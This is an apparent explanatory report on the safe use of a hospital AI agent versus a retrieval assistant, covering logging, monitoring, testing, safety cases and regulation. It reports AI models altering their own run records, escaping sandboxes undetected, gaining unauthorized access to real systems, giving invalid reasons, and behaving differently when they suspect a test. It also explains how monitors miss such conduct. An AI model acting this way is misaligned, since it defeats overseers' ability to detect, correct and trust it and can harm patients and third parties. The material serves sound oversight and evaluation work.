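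The simulation involved no real money or messages, and the four categories were broad. Some of the unwanted actions were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which everyone with an "ask" rule approved. Narrower rules might work better, such as one that allows messages to a known recipient but requires approval for anyone new. The hospital could also write the rules itself instead of leaving them to each doctor. Its software could always let the agent read the guideline, always block it from changing another doctor's prescription, and require approval for a message to a patient, with the date and its source shown on the same screen.

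## What has to be recorded and watched while the system runs?

The hospital can enforce a rule such as "ask before messaging a patient" only if its software detects that a message is about to go out, and it can learn what went wrong only if it kept a record. For a retrieval assistant, a record of each question and answer is usually enough, and someone can review it days later. An agent needs a record of every step, and a few steps need a check before they run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorized actions, and unsanctioned strategies.

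### What each system has to record

A retrieval assistant's record includes the question, the passages the search returned, the version of each document, the answer, a groundedness score and any correction from the user. This record helps a reviewer locate an error. If the assistant recommended a one-day wait after the hospital had moved to two, the document version shows that the index was out of date. If the right passage is missing from the returned passages, the search failed. If the passage is there but the groundedness score is low, the model probably misread it or added something. The user's correction can reveal errors that the score doesn't reflect.

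The hospital's agent needs all of this for its guideline searches, and more for everything else it does.

| Added record | In the hospital | What a reviewer could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The doctor's request, word for word | Whether an action went beyond what she asked |
| Each tool call, with its arguments (the details filled in) and its result | "Create order", with the drug, dose and date, and the ordering system's reply | What the agent did, as opposed to what it reported doing |
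| Identity and permissions | The account that made the call and the access it used | Whether the doctor, the agent or another program changed the record |
| Approvals | Who approved the action, when, and what the screen showed | Whether the doctor saw the date before she signed |
| Memory changes | Any note the agent saved or deleted | Why the same mistake appears with a later patient |
| State before and after | The medication list before and after the order | What to restore |

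The harness should write this record and store it where the agent cannot change it. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own run records, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

### A log in which every entry looks normal

Suppose the patient had her operation on Monday. On Tuesday morning the doctor gives the agent its task, and the harness keeps this log, shortened here:

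| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Doctor's request | "Restart her blood thinner and let her know the date." |
| 9:01 | Agent reads the record summary | Operation on Monday, no special risks listed |
| 9:02 | Agent searches the current guideline | Wait two days, or three if the risk of bleeding is high |
| 9:03 | Agent messages the patient | "You can start your tablets again on Wednesday." |
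| 9:04 | Agent reads the surgeon's notes | Heavy bleeding during the operation, treat as high risk |
| 9:05 | Agent drafts the order | Restart on Thursday |
| 9:20 | Doctor signs the order | Restart on Thursday |
| 9:21 | Agent reports to the doctor | "You have signed the order, and I have messaged the patient." |

Each entry looks fine by itself. The message matches the part of the guideline the agent had read by then, the order has the right date, the doctor was right to sign it, and the final report is true. But the patient still thinks she should restart on Wednesday, a day too early, because the agent wrote to her before it had finished reading the guideline and never corrected the message.

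A monitor that judged one entry at a time would pass all eight, so software has to compare entries to find this mistake. It could hold every message until the doctor has signed the order, or check that the two dates match. Such rules take few resources to run and don't depend on understanding the model, but they catch only failures that somebody anticipated.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) lists two monitoring failures in the risk register of Singapore's Agentic Risk & Capability framework. (This framework is also abbreviated ARC but is separate from Liu and colleagues' scoring method.) The first is delayed detection. When monitoring shows too little of what the agent does, a failure goes unnoticed for longer, does more damage and becomes harder to repair. The second is missing decision traces, without which nobody can reconstruct why the agent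 acted as it did. If the hospital kept only signed orders, it might not learn about the wrong date until the patient bled. If it kept the messages and orders but not what the agent had read, it would see two different dates and not know why they differed.

The framework treats monitoring as part of the design of every agentic system. Organizations rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and add controls for those above their own thresholds. In one worked example, a company assesses a hypothetical agent that searches the web and compiles research reports. Of 38 possible risks, 10 exceeded the company's thresholds, including delayed detection but not missing decision traces. Leaving out missing traces may be reasonable for an agent that only writes reports, but the hospital's agent changes records, and the hospital would need the traces to correct them. Khoo and colleagues have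 not yet tested the framework empirically, so its lists are a starting point for a hospital's own assessment.

### When a check has to happen

A pharmacist can review a sample of the retrieval assistant's answers next week, although a doctor may already have used some of them. Someone needs to check the agent's message to the patient before it goes out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction in the company's monitoring of its own use of AI, between asynchronous monitoring, which does not hold up the agent, and blocking interventions such as sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers that stop an action. Asynchronous monitoring can mean an alarm within seconds or a review weeks later, and these have different drawbacks.

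| | Blocking check | Live alarm | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the hospital | Software holds the message until the doctor has signed the order | Software pages the doctor when the two dates differ | A pharmacist reads a sample of last week's runs |
| Delay | Every checked action waits | The agent doesn't wait, so it keeps acting until someone responds | None for the agent, but the harm may already have happened |
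| False alarms | They stop legitimate work | They interrupt people, who may start to ignore alarms | They waste a reviewer's time |
| Privacy | Software reads the data, and may not need to keep it | Whoever is on call sees patient details | The hospital has to store the records, perhaps for months |

If a check takes two seconds, running it on all 50 steps of a run adds 100 seconds. Running it only on the order and the message adds four. A live alarm adds no waiting time, but if the agent acts every five seconds and the doctor takes three minutes to respond, it completes another

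180 / 5 = 36

actions first. An alarm can still be good enough when the harm comes later than the action. In the log, an alarm at 9:05 would have left the ward almost a day to phone the patient. If the message had told her to take a tablet immediately, the alarm would probably have come too late, and only a blocking check would have helped.

AISI committed to monitoring its own tests in real time after the cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to adding this monitoring, tightening limits on internet access and reviewing how it designs tests before resuming them.

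False alarms can make a monitor useless even when its error rate is low. Suppose the hospital's agents take 100,000 actions a month, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, the rate at which Claude Code's approval classifier wrongly blocked employees' tool calls in Anthropic's first tests. That makes about 400 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

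9 / (9 + 400) ≈ 2.2%

Staff would investigate about 44 false alarms for every real one and would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Monitoring only the actions that change something would greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If there are 4,000 such actions, and they include all 10 harmful ones, the same monitor would produce about 16 false alarms, and 36% of its alarms would be real. The hospital would still record the other 96,000 actions for later review.

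Later review works best for common errors. If 2% of the retrieval assistant's answers are wrong, a random sample of 150 will very likely include at least one of them. If one agent run in 1,000 goes wrong, a sample of the same size will probably include none:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95  and  1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.14

An agent's log also creates a privacy problem, because it can become a second copy of everything the agent read. Engineers who have no access to patient records might find laboratory results in it. The hospital can store a pointer to the version of the record the agent read instead of its text, limit who can open the log, and delete entries after a set time. But deleting them early makes investigation harder. Anthropic found the false police tip more than two months after Claude sent it, and a log that deleted entries after 30 days would no longer have contained it.

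### A second model as monitor

People cannot read every trajectory, and fixed rules miss failures that nobody expected, so developers often use a second model as a monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one frontier agent reviews another agent's actions and the text in which that agent plans them. The harness might send the monitor the user's goal and the run so far, and the monitor might return a score for how suspicious the run looks. The software could alert a person if the score passes one threshold and block the next action if it passes a higher one. A monitor that received the hospital's whole log could detect the conflicting dates even if nobody had written a rule about them.

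However, the monitor could notice them only if it received both entries. Sending it more of the run takes more computing power, exposes more patient data, and could let planted text mislead the monitor as well as the agent. The two models may also share weaknesses, particularly if they come from the same developer. A monitor that misreads the guideline in the same way as the agent will approve the agent's mistake.

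AISI tested a monitor that saw only an agent's actions. The researchers told models to try to get out of a simulated sandbox. In the least protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, 凤凰网 reported, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% leaves out the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of its runs in the test overall. If it refused equally often in this version, the share of all runs that ended in an undetected escape was

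0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

This was a pre-release model with its safeguards turned off, so the figure doesn't predict how often the released product would escape. The comparison with earlier models is more worrying because it suggests that monitors given only a model's actions are becoming less effective. These monitors still caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### Reading the model's reasoning

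Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text can reveal a problem that the actions don't. In the log, the agent's reasoning at 9:05 might have included "the surgeon's note makes her high risk, so the date is now Thursday". A monitor that read this would have reason to check what the agent had already told the patient. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that the text is informative because it contains thinking that helps the model reach its answer, not just commentary written afterwards.

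OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model could perform similarly and be easier to monitor, though it would use more computing power.

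One of the paper's methods is to change something in the agent's environment and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the agent's behavior changed. The hospital could add a false note about bleeding to a test patient's record. If the restart date moves by a day, a monitor reading the agent's reasoning should be able to identify the note as the cause. If it can't, the hospital should not rely on that reasoning to explain real mistakes. The paper concluded that most frontier models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

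A model can also write down a bad reason for what it does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated the incident in AISI's cybersecurity test by running simulated copies of it. Claude Mythos 5 frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less markedly. A monitor that accepted the written explanation could mistake a real attack for a harmless exercise. This type of failure is especially hard to catch because monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, as Brodsky (2026) reported in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*.

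### What AISI measured in December 2026

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight might change. They found that many of the properties it relies on were likely to erode unless someone intervened. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor called existing oversight "pretty decent", but also "not great, not terrible". By December, after pre-release tests of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

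Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that researchers estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models they had tested was about six minutes. Working out a restart date from a guideline takes much less than 40 minutes, so an agent might do it, correctly or incorrectly, without leaving any reasoning for a monitor to read.

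Newer models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

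The 96% figure does not show how often the model behaved differently, or even how often it concluded it was in a test. Anthropic's audit, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its text, came closer to measuring an effect on behavior. A second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is not a subset of the 96%, because the tests differed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This gives the hospital a reason to keep watching an agent after it has passed its tests, because it may behave differently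 on the ward.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. But its researchers see no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Redwood Research (2026) warned in September that monitoring could rapidly become much harder if models reason internally over many steps, or if agents communicate through internal signals instead of text. It wants AI companies to report regularly, with outside verification, on how far their designs allow this.

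### Reading the model's internal activity

If a model does more of its thinking without writing it down, a monitor can try to read that thinking directly from the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes safety work likely to pay off within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations. Part of the reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

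The team's "Jacobian lens" is an example of a tool that reads activations. In simplified form, it computes

*r* = *J* · *h*, with *J* = (*J*₁ + … + *J*ₙ) / *n*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer. Each Jacobian, *J*₁ to *J*ₙ, is a table of how small changes in those activations would affect the model's later computations, measured at one of *n* positions in a large amount of text. *J* is the average of these Jacobians, and *r* is the result, which software translates into words for the concepts the model is representing. These words might include "test" or "simulation" even when the written reasoning mentions neither.

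Some positions give very noisy measurements, which distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and largely discarding the groups that gave poor readouts. The new version more reliably brought out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, although they caution that the result is preliminary. These readouts indicate which concepts are active, but someone still has to judge whether a concept such as "simulation" explains an action or was merely active at the time.

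Lindsey writes that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations because its outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. These monitors need access to the model's internals, which a hospital does not have if it uses a commercial model over the internet. The hospital would depend on the developer to run the monitor and pass on any warning in time. It can still keep its own log, and software can compare the date in a message with the date in a signed order however little the model writes down.

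## What evidence would show that the system is safe enough to use?

The hospital has to decide whether to switch a system on before logs and monitoring can help. For a retrieval assistant, testing with a few hundred well-chosen questions can provide most of the evidence. The hospital also has to test an agent's intermediate actions, and even thousands of runs without a failure may not be enough if the agent will run thousands of times a day.

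### Testing a retrieval assistant

Suppose a pharmacist writes 100 questions about blood thinners. The hospital's guideline answers 80 of them, and for each of these she marks the paragraph that contains the answer. The guideline has no answer to the other 20. She keeps the set fixed so that she can run it again after any change and compare the results. These invented results show what she would measure:

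| Measurement | What she counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Answerable questions for which the search returned the marked paragraph | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Correctness | Answerable questions that the assistant answered correctly | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Groundedness | Claims in the answers that the retrieved passages support | 240 of 250 (96%) |
| Citation accuracy | Citations that support the sentence next to them | 111 of 120 (92.5%) |
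| Correct refusal | Unanswerable questions to which the assistant replied that the guideline has no answer | 17 of 20 (85%) |

If all 72 correct answers came from the 76 questions with the right paragraph, the score for correctness splits into two parts:

76/80 × 72/76 ≈ 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90

Four answers failed because of the search and another four because of the model. A better model alone could not raise the score above 95% unless it used information from outside the guideline. The pharmacist has to check the answers against the current guideline, because the groundedness score doesn't show whether a passage is outdated.

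How much the three failed refusals matter depends on how often doctors ask questions that the guideline doesn't cover. If 5% of real questions fall outside it, unsupported answers would make up 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% of all replies. If 40% do, the figure is 6%. Twenty questions are also too few to measure the failure rate well, since three failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. An assistant that refused every question would score 20 out of 20 here, so the pharmacist should also count how often it wrongly refuses one of the other 80.

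### Why an agent needs more than this

An agent that can choose among ten actions at each of ten steps has

10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10¹⁰

possible sequences, or ten billion. Checking one per second would take more than 300 years. The hospital's agent may take 50 steps, and this count treats "create order" as a single action whatever the dose and date. Most of the sequences are absurd, and the agent would never produce them, but nobody can list in advance the ones it will produce.

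The same sequence of actions can also have different results, because they depend on the state of other systems. For example, a cardiologist may change the prescription after the agent reads the medication list but before it drafts the order. The agent then does exactly what it did in the test, but the patient ends up with two blood thinners.

An agent can also take a forbidden step and still produce a correct result. It might write the correct order after opening another patient's record, and a test that looked only at the order would pass it. *τ*-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, compares the final state of a database with the expected one. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites research showing that checks of this kind gave credit to runs that broke the required procedure or returned nothing.

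The hospital can design the software to reduce how much it has to test. If the software blocks every message until the doctor has signed the order, the hospital can test that one rule instead of every sequence in which the agent might send a message too early. It still has to test how the agent behaves wherever the rules leave it a choice.

### Sandboxes and whole trajectories

The hospital should run those tests in a sandbox. It could build a copy of its record system that holds only invented patients, an ordering system that places no real orders, and a message tool that delivers only to a test mailbox.

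A faulty sandbox makes the test itself dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected. The hospital should therefore try to connect to outside systems from inside its sandbox before running the agent there.

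Finding such incidents afterwards is hard too. Anthropic's AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four cases, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic identified these in August, scanned them, and found the fourth case, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out and found no further cases as serious.

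To score a whole trajectory, the pharmacist writes down what must happen, in what order, and what must not happen. For example, the agent must read the surgeon's notes before it sets a date, and it must never open another patient's record. Software can check both rules. For anything that requires judgment, such as whether a message is misleading, she may need a second model to read the run, and she has to test that model too. *trajectory-judge* tests such models on runs whose correct verdict is known from how the researchers built them, so any alarm on a clean run is false. The paper also cites evidence that models used as judges have trouble catching an agent that falsely reports it has finished.

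*AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents, sensibly uses fixed checks to decide whether a run passes and a model to add a diagnosis. In a sample of labeled cases, the model agreed with each of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

### Repeated runs and deliberate faults

One successful run shows that the agent can do the task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that one success doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again, handle different wording or keep working when its tools fail.

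*ReliabilityBench* (2026) varies all three. It repeats each task and rewords it, first lightly, with synonyms or a different date format, and then more heavily, with irrelevant details or a correction halfway through. It also puts a layer of software between the agent and its tools. At random tool calls, this layer gives the agent either an error message, such as a timeout, or an altered version of the tool's real reply, a technique called fault injection. The benchmark ran each configuration only twice, which is too few to find occasional failures. An agent that fails one run in ten would pass both with a probability of 0.9² = 81%.

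Faults that produce an error message are easier for an agent to handle, because the message shows that something went wrong. *AgentCheck* also tests a harder kind, in which a user asks for the most recent population figure and the tool returns the 2011 census (about 1.21 billion) instead of the 2024 figure (about 1.43 billion). The only clue is the year in the reply. Three of five agents presented the old number as current, while the other two detected the old date and gave the 2024 figure. The hospital could run the same test with a kidney result from last year, which would be more dangerous to mistake for a current one.

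*AgentCheck* reran 36 scenarios by replaying stored tool replies, and every run passed or failed as it had before. Keeping the replies identical makes it easy to see what a fault changed, but it leaves out much of the variation that the agent would meet on the ward. The method is therefore better for finding the causes of failures than for estimating how often they occur.

*SSCBench* (2026), which examined 1,191 runs with planted faults, argues that testers can conclude an agent ignored contrary evidence only if that evidence had become visible to the agent before it first used the false fact. Suppose the tester plants a false kidney result, the surgeon's notes contain the true one, and the agent orders the wrong dose. If the agent opened the notes after drafting the order, it drafted the order without comparing the two results. The hospital would then need a rule that the agent reads the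 notes first, and a model that is better at resolving conflicts might not help.

### Stopping and undoing

Summer Yue couldn't use her phone to stop her agent. The hospital can test for this problem in the sandbox by pressing stop at every step of a run, from every device staff would use, and counting the actions the agent still completes. It should also check what state each stop leaves the patient's case in. If the stop comes after the message but before the order, the patient has a restart date but no prescription, so someone has to receive a list of unfinished work.

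To test whether they can undo a change, staff restore the medication list from the log and compare it with the original. They should repeat the test with a second doctor changing the list before the restore, because restoring the whole earlier version would erase her change. Staff cannot recall a message that the patient has read, so for that step they test whether the ward can find the affected patients and phone them before they take a tablet.

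### What clean runs prove

Suppose the agent gets through all of this without a failure. If it fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound because a higher failure rate would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

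| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

3,000 clean runs support the claim that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. A vendor with several hundred hospitals might run the agent 10,000 times a day, and that bound would then allow up to ten failures a day. On a ward with 20 runs a day, it allows up to one failure every 50 days. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

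A single failure in the 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. If the developers fix the cause, the count should start again, because the other 2,999 runs came from a different version of the agent.

Real products have failures that are too rare for a test of this size. In its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found some unwanted actions, aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. If a failure occurred in one run out of 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 runs would be

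1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

Whether a bound of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends partly on what the agent replaces. If doctors now give the wrong restart date to one patient in 200, an agent that stays below 1 in 1,000 would be a clear improvement. The hospital needs to measure its current error rate to make this comparison, and it needs to set its target before it sees the agent's test results.

### When test runs don't represent real use

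The 3/*n* rule assumes that the runs are independent, that the scoring catches every failure, and that the test cases resemble real ones. None of these assumptions is likely to hold completely.

In AuthorizationBench, an agent that failed a task once tended to fail it again. If the hospital runs 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, the 3,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 100, and the bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%. New scenarios add more evidence than repeats do, although repeats still help find failures that appear only some of the time. Missed failures raise the bound less. If the scoring catches 80% of failures, the bound for 3,000 runs rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

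An unrepresentative mix of patients does more damage. Suppose that only 300 of the 3,000 test runs involve complicated patients, because simple cases are easier to invent. For complicated patients, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If they make up half the real ward, the test can't rule out an overall failure rate of

0.5 × 1% = 0.5%

even if the agent never fails on simple patients. That is 50 failures a day at 10,000 runs, or five times the headline figure.

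In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) call for tests on representative consecutive patients (everyone who arrives, not selected cases), results broken down by subgroup, and trials that follow new patients instead of relying on old records. Few agents have this kind of evidence. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 223 studies in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* and found that research remains largely confined to benchmarks and controlled settings. A hospital that buys an agent will probably have to collect much of the evidence itself.

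The agent may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small and tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark.

### The sandbox results for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's evaluation of its own models was large enough to detect big differences between them, but not small ones. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used material from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Chance can't explain a drop of that size. With 1,800 scenarios, the margin of error on the 3.1% is about 0.8 percentage points, so the test can't show whether Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5, which scored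 3.3%.

The results of a second test are less favorable. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. Faisal reports that the test has 26 such environments and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that the helpful item may be a password or a file. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but only 0.6% to 1.6% involved using what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The figure for Mythos 5 was 25.8%.

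So the same generation of models can appear to break out of its sandbox in 3% of cases or in almost a third, depending on the scenarios and on what counts as breaking out. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because both tests were designed to show what models do under temptation, and the second ran the models without the released products' safeguards.

In the second test, the prompt also strongly affected how often the models reached outside the sandbox. They did so 68% to 96% less often when the instructions named the type of sandbox and set out six rules about its limits. Removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure changed the rate by at most six percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox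 also helped. Misuse fell to zero in five of the six models when the rules, the reporting tool and an automatic check on actions were used together.

If that means no misuse in all 1,700 scenarios, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.18% on the misuse rate. Even this bound is optimistic, because the scenarios share 26 environments and so are not independent. The results give the hospital a good reason to prefer Mythos 5.2 to Mythos 5 in an agent that must stay within limits. They don't show whether Mythos 5.2 would get a restart date right, since the tasks came from software development and operations.

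### Putting the evidence into a safety case

No single test covers everything, so the hospital needs a way to combine the results. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A safety case breaks one main claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence and assumptions behind each. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants.

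Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 follows much of this form. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims. One of them, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, has four supporting claims, including ones about experience with earlier models and the company's tests for misalignment. The report rates some of these as "unlikely" and others as only "somewhat unlikely", which makes the weaker parts of the argument easier to find. Another of the eight claims is that the company has considered enough kinds of threat, which is useful to state openly because every safety case depends on it. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

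For the hospital, the main claim might be that restarting blood thinners with the system's help harms no more patients than the present practice does. Here is a sketch for both systems:

| Claim | Evidence for the retrieval assistant | Evidence for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The guideline in the index is current | A daily comparison with the official version | The same |
| The system finds the right passage and reports it correctly | The fixed set of questions | The same questions, and the dates and doses in test orders |
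| It declines when the guideline has no answer | The unanswerable questions | Runs in which it should stop and ask |
| Doctors catch the errors that remain | A trial with errors planted in answers | A trial with errors planted in orders and messages |
| It acts only for the patient and purpose the doctor named | Not needed | Limits on its account, and scores for whole trajectories |
| No message goes out before a signature | Not needed | Tests of the software that holds messages |
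| Broken tools and old data don't lead to wrong orders | Not needed | Fault injection |
| Text planted in a patient's record can't change an order or message | Not needed, because it reads only the guideline | Attacks in the sandbox, and limits on what outside text can affect |
| Staff can stop it and repair what it did | Not needed | Stopping and undoing at every step |
| Staff can reconstruct any action | Not needed | An exercise in explaining a past run from its log |

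The last six claims are new for the agent, and they make the whole argument weaker even if each is well supported. Suppose the hospital is 95% sure of each claim and needs all of them to be true. In the worst case, its confidence in the whole argument is

1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80%  for the retrieval assistant, and  1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50%  for the agent

This is a pessimistic calculation, because some claims can make up for others. If planted text changes a message, the doctor may still notice before she approves it. But the hospital should be careful about how often it relies on her. If she is the backup for five other claims, the case really depends on one claim, and that claim may be the weakest, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment let 86% of dangerous commands through.

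Some of the new claims are easier to prove than the old ones. A few dozen tests and a reading of the code can show that the software holds every message until the doctor signs, but no number of test questions can prove that a model will always read a paragraph correctly. This is a good reason to base as much of the agent's safety case as possible on the software around the model rather than on the model's behavior.

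### Staged release

Even a good safety case contains assumptions that only real use can test, so the hospital can introduce the agent gradually. At first, the agent could work on real cases without its orders and messages being sent, and the pharmacist would compare them with what the doctors did. This would test the agent on a representative mix of patients without putting them at risk, but it is slow because 3,000 runs take 150 days at 20 runs a day. It also can't show whether doctors catch the agent's errors, because they never see its drafts.

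Next, the agent could draft orders on one ward, without sending messages. After that it could send messages that a doctor has approved, and then move to other wards. The hospital should decide beforehand what would return the agent to the previous stage, such as one wrong date reaching a patient, because the people who run a successful pilot will be reluctant to stop it. Baydili and colleagues also call for studies of how a system fits into clinical work, and for monitoring after it is introduced. They think agents increase the need for limited permissions, auditable records, recovery from errors and ways to hand a case to a person.

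Developers can limit who gets access to a system, as well as releasing it in stages. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

### Testing again after a change

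The evidence describes one combination of model, tools, prompt and permissions. Changing any of them can undermine part of the safety case, and a table can help the hospital decide which tests to repeat:

| What changes | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor installs a newer version | Everything, because any behavior may have changed |
| Tool | The agent can now query the pharmacy's stock | Faults in the new tool, text planted in its replies, and its use together with the old tools |
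| Prompt | A new line tells the agent to avoid unnecessary questions | Whether it oversteps, and whether it still stops when the guideline has no answer |
| Permission | The agent's account covers the whole ward instead of one patient | Whether it opens other patients' records, and what an attacker could now reach |

The prompt is the easiest of these to overlook because someone can change it in a minute without touching any code. In Anthropic's sandbox results, a few sentences shifted the rate by more than 20 points, which suggests treating a new prompt almost like a new model. The retrieval assistant also needs retesting, particularly when its documents change, but the pharmacist can rerun her 100 questions overnight.

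Changes to a vendor's safeguards also matter. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. The drop in blocks doesn't show whether they are, because the filter could be raising fewer false alarms or missing more harmful requests. To tell the two apart, a tester needs requests already known to be harmful or harmless.

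A hospital that uses a model over the internet may not learn that the vendor has replaced it. The hospital's contract should therefore lock the model version, or at least require enough notice to repeat the tests before a new version is used on the ward.

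## How do rules in health care, banking and government treat the difference?

Few official rules distinguish retrieval assistants from agents by name. In US health care, a system's legal status depends largely on who receives its advice and whether that person can check it. US banking guidance on testing models covers neither design. Cybersecurity agencies and Singapore's government have written advice specifically for agents, focusing on what an agent can access and change.

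### Health care: can the clinician check the basis?

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on January 29, explains which software qualifies. The law is binding but the guidance is not, so a company may use another approach that satisfies the law. Exempt software has to meet four criteria:

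1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

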